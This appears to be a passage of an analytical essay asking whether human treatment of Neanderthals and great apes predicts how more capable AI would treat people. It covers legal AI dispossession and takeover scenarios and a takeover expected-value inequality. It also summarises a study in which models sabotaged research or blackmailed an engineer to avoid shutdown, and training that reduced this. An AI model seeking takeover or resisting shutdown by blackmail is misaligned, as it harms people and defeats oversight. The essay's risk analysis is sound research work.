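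Even if an AI depended on people, that would protect them only weakly. Humans depend completely on plants and have still cleared about a third of the world's forests, while keeping the crops they wanted. An AI that needed miners and chip engineers would not necessarily need anyone else. A useful group can also stop being needed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920, when farms and cities relied on them, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over the work. Farmers stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, which required no hostility toward them.

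Richards and colleagues are therefore right about the present, and probably about the next few years, provided people keep control of the supply chain. Their argument gives no reason for confidence about a fully automated economy, as they partly acknowledge.

### Six cases or one

Richards and colleagues also say they know of no non-human species whose greater intelligence led it to drive a less intelligent one to extinction. If there is none, *Homo sapiens* is the only example, so extra cases involving it add much less evidence than they seem to.

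Suppose that someone collects six cases, such as two extinct hominins and four declining apes. She judges each case three times as likely if capable agents generally displace weaker ones than if they don't. If the cases are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729

The evidence then favours general displacement by 729 to 1. If she began with even odds, she should now be 99.9% sure.

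But suppose all six turned out badly because *Homo sapiens* happens to be an expansionist species. Then, once she knows about one case, the other five give her no further evidence about capable agents in general. The ratio stays at about 3 to 1, and she should be only 75% sure. Someone who started out 10% sure of general displacement would end up 99% sure on the first calculation and 25% sure on the second.

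The truth lies between these extremes. Statisticians use a simple formula for the number of independent observations that *n* related ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the observations, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.2, six cases count as three independent ones, and the evidence is 27 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.7, and the evidence is between 6 and 7 to 1.

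Human conduct varies: ice-age hunters and modern governments behave differently, and people treated mountain gorillas much better than Grauer's gorillas. But every case involves the same kind of agent, so the cases are probably highly correlated as evidence about AI. We can learn a great deal about humans from several cases, but only a little more about AI than we learned from the first. The same problem applies to evidence for optimism, since six rescued ape populations would mostly be evidence about people.

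### Which relatives to count

The record also depends on which species we count. Researchers have named roughly a dozen extinct species in the genus *Homo*, but most disappeared long before *Homo sapiens* spread around the world, so we posed no danger to them. Including them all, with the Neanderthals as the one fairly well-documented case, gives a rate of about 8%. If we count only the relatives that were probably still alive when *Homo sapiens* spread across Eurasia, we are left with the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and possibly *Homo luzonensis*, all of which are extinct.

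That doesn't make the rate 100%, because *Homo sapiens* may not have been responsible in every case. The earlier estimates of the probability that it was responsible were 85–90% for the Neanderthals, 60–70% for the Denisovans and at most 50% for *Homo floresiensis*. Together, they imply that *Homo sapiens* caused about two of the three extinctions, and fewer if we count only those due to superior capability. The number falls further if absorption counts as survival.

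The choice of unit matters just as much for the apes. All seven species survive, but most of their populations have shrunk. Counting species therefore supports a more optimistic reading than counting individuals, though both counts are accurate. The number of individuals matters more to a person wondering what AI would mean for her and her children, since *Homo sapiens* could survive as a species with a few thousand members.

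The cases relevant to AI are those in which the stronger party wants something the weaker one is using, and these include most of the apes. Some people widen the sample to every species humans live alongside, which makes catastrophe look rare because humans leave most plankton and jellyfish alone. But few people want anything that plankton need.

### Where the cases differ

Even with a perfect count of our relatives, we would not know how closely their situation matches ours. The table compares the cases on five features that could affect how the weaker party fares.

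| Feature | *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals | Humans and great apes | AI and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shaped the stronger party | Evolution and its own culture | Evolution and its own culture | Human developers |
| Law covering both | None known | Human law, which apes can't use themselves | Human law, which humans still control |
| Time over which power shifted | Thousands of years | Centuries | Possibly years or decades |
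| Gap in ability | Small, if any | Very large | Uneven now, possibly very large later |
| What both parties need | Nearly everything | Mainly land | Electricity, land, minerals and water |

### Design and training

The biggest difference is that humans choose much of what goes into an AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who joined the 2024 exchange, compares developers to people looking after a nursery of babies who, according to an oracle, will have enormous influence on the world. He thinks those people should take unusual care over the babies' upbringing.

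Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is one attempt to do so. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), it forbids Claude to assist in genocide or an illegitimate seizure of power, or to undermine human oversight of AI, and it gives reasons for its values and rules. But writing down a value does not guarantee that a model will have it. The constitution's writers put safety ahead of ethics mainly because they worry that their efforts to give Claude good enough values "will fail", according to a passage reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026).

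Whether training works depends on whether a model behaves well in situations its trainers never thought of. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional scenarios in which a model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities 22% of the time.

The team first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

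A quite different set of examples did equally well with about 1/28 as much data. In these conversations, the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The model applied something it had learned from advising people to its own conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the team didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better.

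In another experiment, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

These results are encouraging, but they also show how a good test score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they didn't test, that they ran most experiments on smaller models, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other training rewarded it. Even a model that failed only 1% of the time would fail about ten times in 1,000 such temptations.

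Seven months later, Lindsey was more cautious, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over from one kind of situation to another, while Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. Developers can influence what AI systems do, but they can't yet rely on that influence in unfamiliar conditions, and a world in which AI had overtaken humans would be very unfamiliar.

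Domestication is a closer historical parallel to training than anything that happened to the Neanderthals. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding the tamest foxes he could find on fur farms, and within about ten generations some of their descendants wagged their tails and sought out human company. So people can shape another creature's temperament by selection. But the foxes were never going to become more capable than their breeders, and they couldn't work out which traits the breeders wanted and fake them.

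Human design therefore weakens both arguments from history. People could make AI kinder than humans have been to apes, but they could also make it worse, for instance by rewarding the wrong behaviour. If training succeeds and counts as an ordinary method of building AI, that would support alignment by default but not the protection argument, because the kindness would come from the training rather than from capability or kinship.

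### Institutions and law

As far as anyone knows, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* shared no courts, contracts or property rights. A Neanderthal band whose hunting ground was filling up with strangers could fight, leave or put up with it. Humans will already have governments, police and ownership of the data centres when they meet more capable AI. This advantage makes Barnett's picture of AIs growing rich by lawful trade more plausible than an equivalent story about the ice age.

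The advantage lasts only while people can enforce the law or those who can enforce it choose to respect it. Between 1778 and 1871 the United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations, and it broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. But in 2020 the Supreme Court relied on some of them when it ruled that a large part of eastern Oklahoma is still a Creek reservation for the purposes of criminal law. Legal promises can outlast a loss of power, but many people lost their homes or their lives long before a court upheld this one.

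Cotton-Barratt described how AIs might dispossess humans legally. After a peaceful takeover, the AIs might conclude that people were using too many resources, reduce human rights by legitimate means, and then cull the population, leaving a small number in something like a nature reserve. This would closely resemble what has happened to many apes.

Barnett is less troubled by a peaceful takeover. He says people would have no good reason to object if robots identical to humans in everything but material lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth. That may be right if the robots felt and thought as people do. But his argument is about whether such a world would be good overall, and it doesn't establish that the biological humans in it would survive or keep their land.

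Law is therefore a reason for optimism for now, especially while no AI or group of AIs could defeat everyone else. The ape cases suggest that legal protection would become less reliable later, since laws have helped apes most where people had little to lose by obeying them or were willing to pay for guards.

### Speed

Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped in Europe for about 7,000 years, but AI could overtake people within a single career, partly because software is easy to copy. A revived population of 1,000 Neanderthals growing by 3% a year, which is fast for humans, would take about 540 years to reach eight billion. If 1,000 AI workers doubled every year, they would take 23 years to reach the same number.

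The possible speed of a human decline mostly favours pessimism. Mountain gorillas declined slowly enough for people to change their minds while a few hundred were left. A faster decline could be over before a concerned minority had persuaded anyone. A sudden shift would also give human institutions less time to adapt.

One advantage of the speed of AI development is that developers can retrain a model in months if they find that it treats people badly, whereas human attitudes towards apes took generations to change. Developers would need to find this out while they could still retrain the model, so a period in which AI is useful but not yet dominant could be very valuable.

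### The size of the gap

How much that period helps depends on how far ahead of people AI gets, and how easily it could take over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on AIs that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If an AI might fail, its decision becomes more complicated. Suppose it has a probability *p* of succeeding, and values success at *S*, failure at *F* and its best peaceful alternative at *L*. It has reason to try only if

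*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *L*

If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and a peaceful, lawful alternative at 80, it gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 80%. People can make an attempt less attractive by making failure more likely or by offering the AI a better alternative. An AI that is certain to win will try for even a small gain unless it objects to taking over. Carlsmith adds that weaker AIs could help people improve safety research and security before much stronger ones arrive.

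A small gap is therefore safer when the danger is a deliberate takeover. But humans displaced other hominins and great apes mostly by pursuing other goals, and a small advantage can be enough for that, as the Neanderthals' fate may show. Carlsmith's inequality doesn't cover AIs that displace people without choosing to.

A very large gap could also undermine the benefits of having designed the AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had aligned humans with the ants' wishes. In one of his scenarios, humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed vast numbers of anteaters to release and kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and they cannot object to it because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

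In another scenario, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. The humans can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies die. In a third scenario, a council of humans studies what ants would want if they understood physics, and its members disagree about how to interpret the ants.

Conitzer assumes that the ants' alignment techniques work as intended, so his scenarios concern a problem that would remain even after successful training. He notes that the analogy is imperfect, because humans and ants both evolved, whereas humans build AI. Unlike ants, humans can also reason about situations they have never met and describe their wishes in language, such as the wish not to die of a fungus. The scenarios are still a reason to expect less from human design as the gap grows, and they count against inferring safety from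 the good behaviour of systems that people can still understand and correct.

### Needing the same things

AIs don't eat, so they are less direct rivals to humans than *Homo sapiens* was to the Neanderthals. This is a reason for optimism as long as AI industry remains small.

Under the valley equation, if each newcomer used only a hundredth as much of what the residents needed as a resident did, it would take a hundred times as many newcomers to displace the residents. Different needs therefore delay the point at which people lose out, but an industry that doubled every year would grow a hundredfold in less than seven years. Its by-products could also do harm before then, as those of the Devonian plants did even though the plants weren't competing with other species for food.

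Competition between AIs could push expansion that far even if none of them disliked people. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, in which humans no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures, while the other spends less on pleasure and more on resources and technology. If their economies started at the same size and the first grew by 9% a year and the second by 10%, the second would be about two and a half times as large after a century and might then take over the first. The article recommends that people keep an economic role, but it doesn't explain how they could once machines did everything better and more cheaply.

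The same article offers a more hopeful precedent. Bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after animals and plants evolved, because larger organisms created new ways of living without eliminating all the old ones. Machines might similarly mine the outer planets, harvest sunlight in space and leave the Earth to humans. But animals and plants need bacteria to survive, whereas a fully automated economy could run without people.
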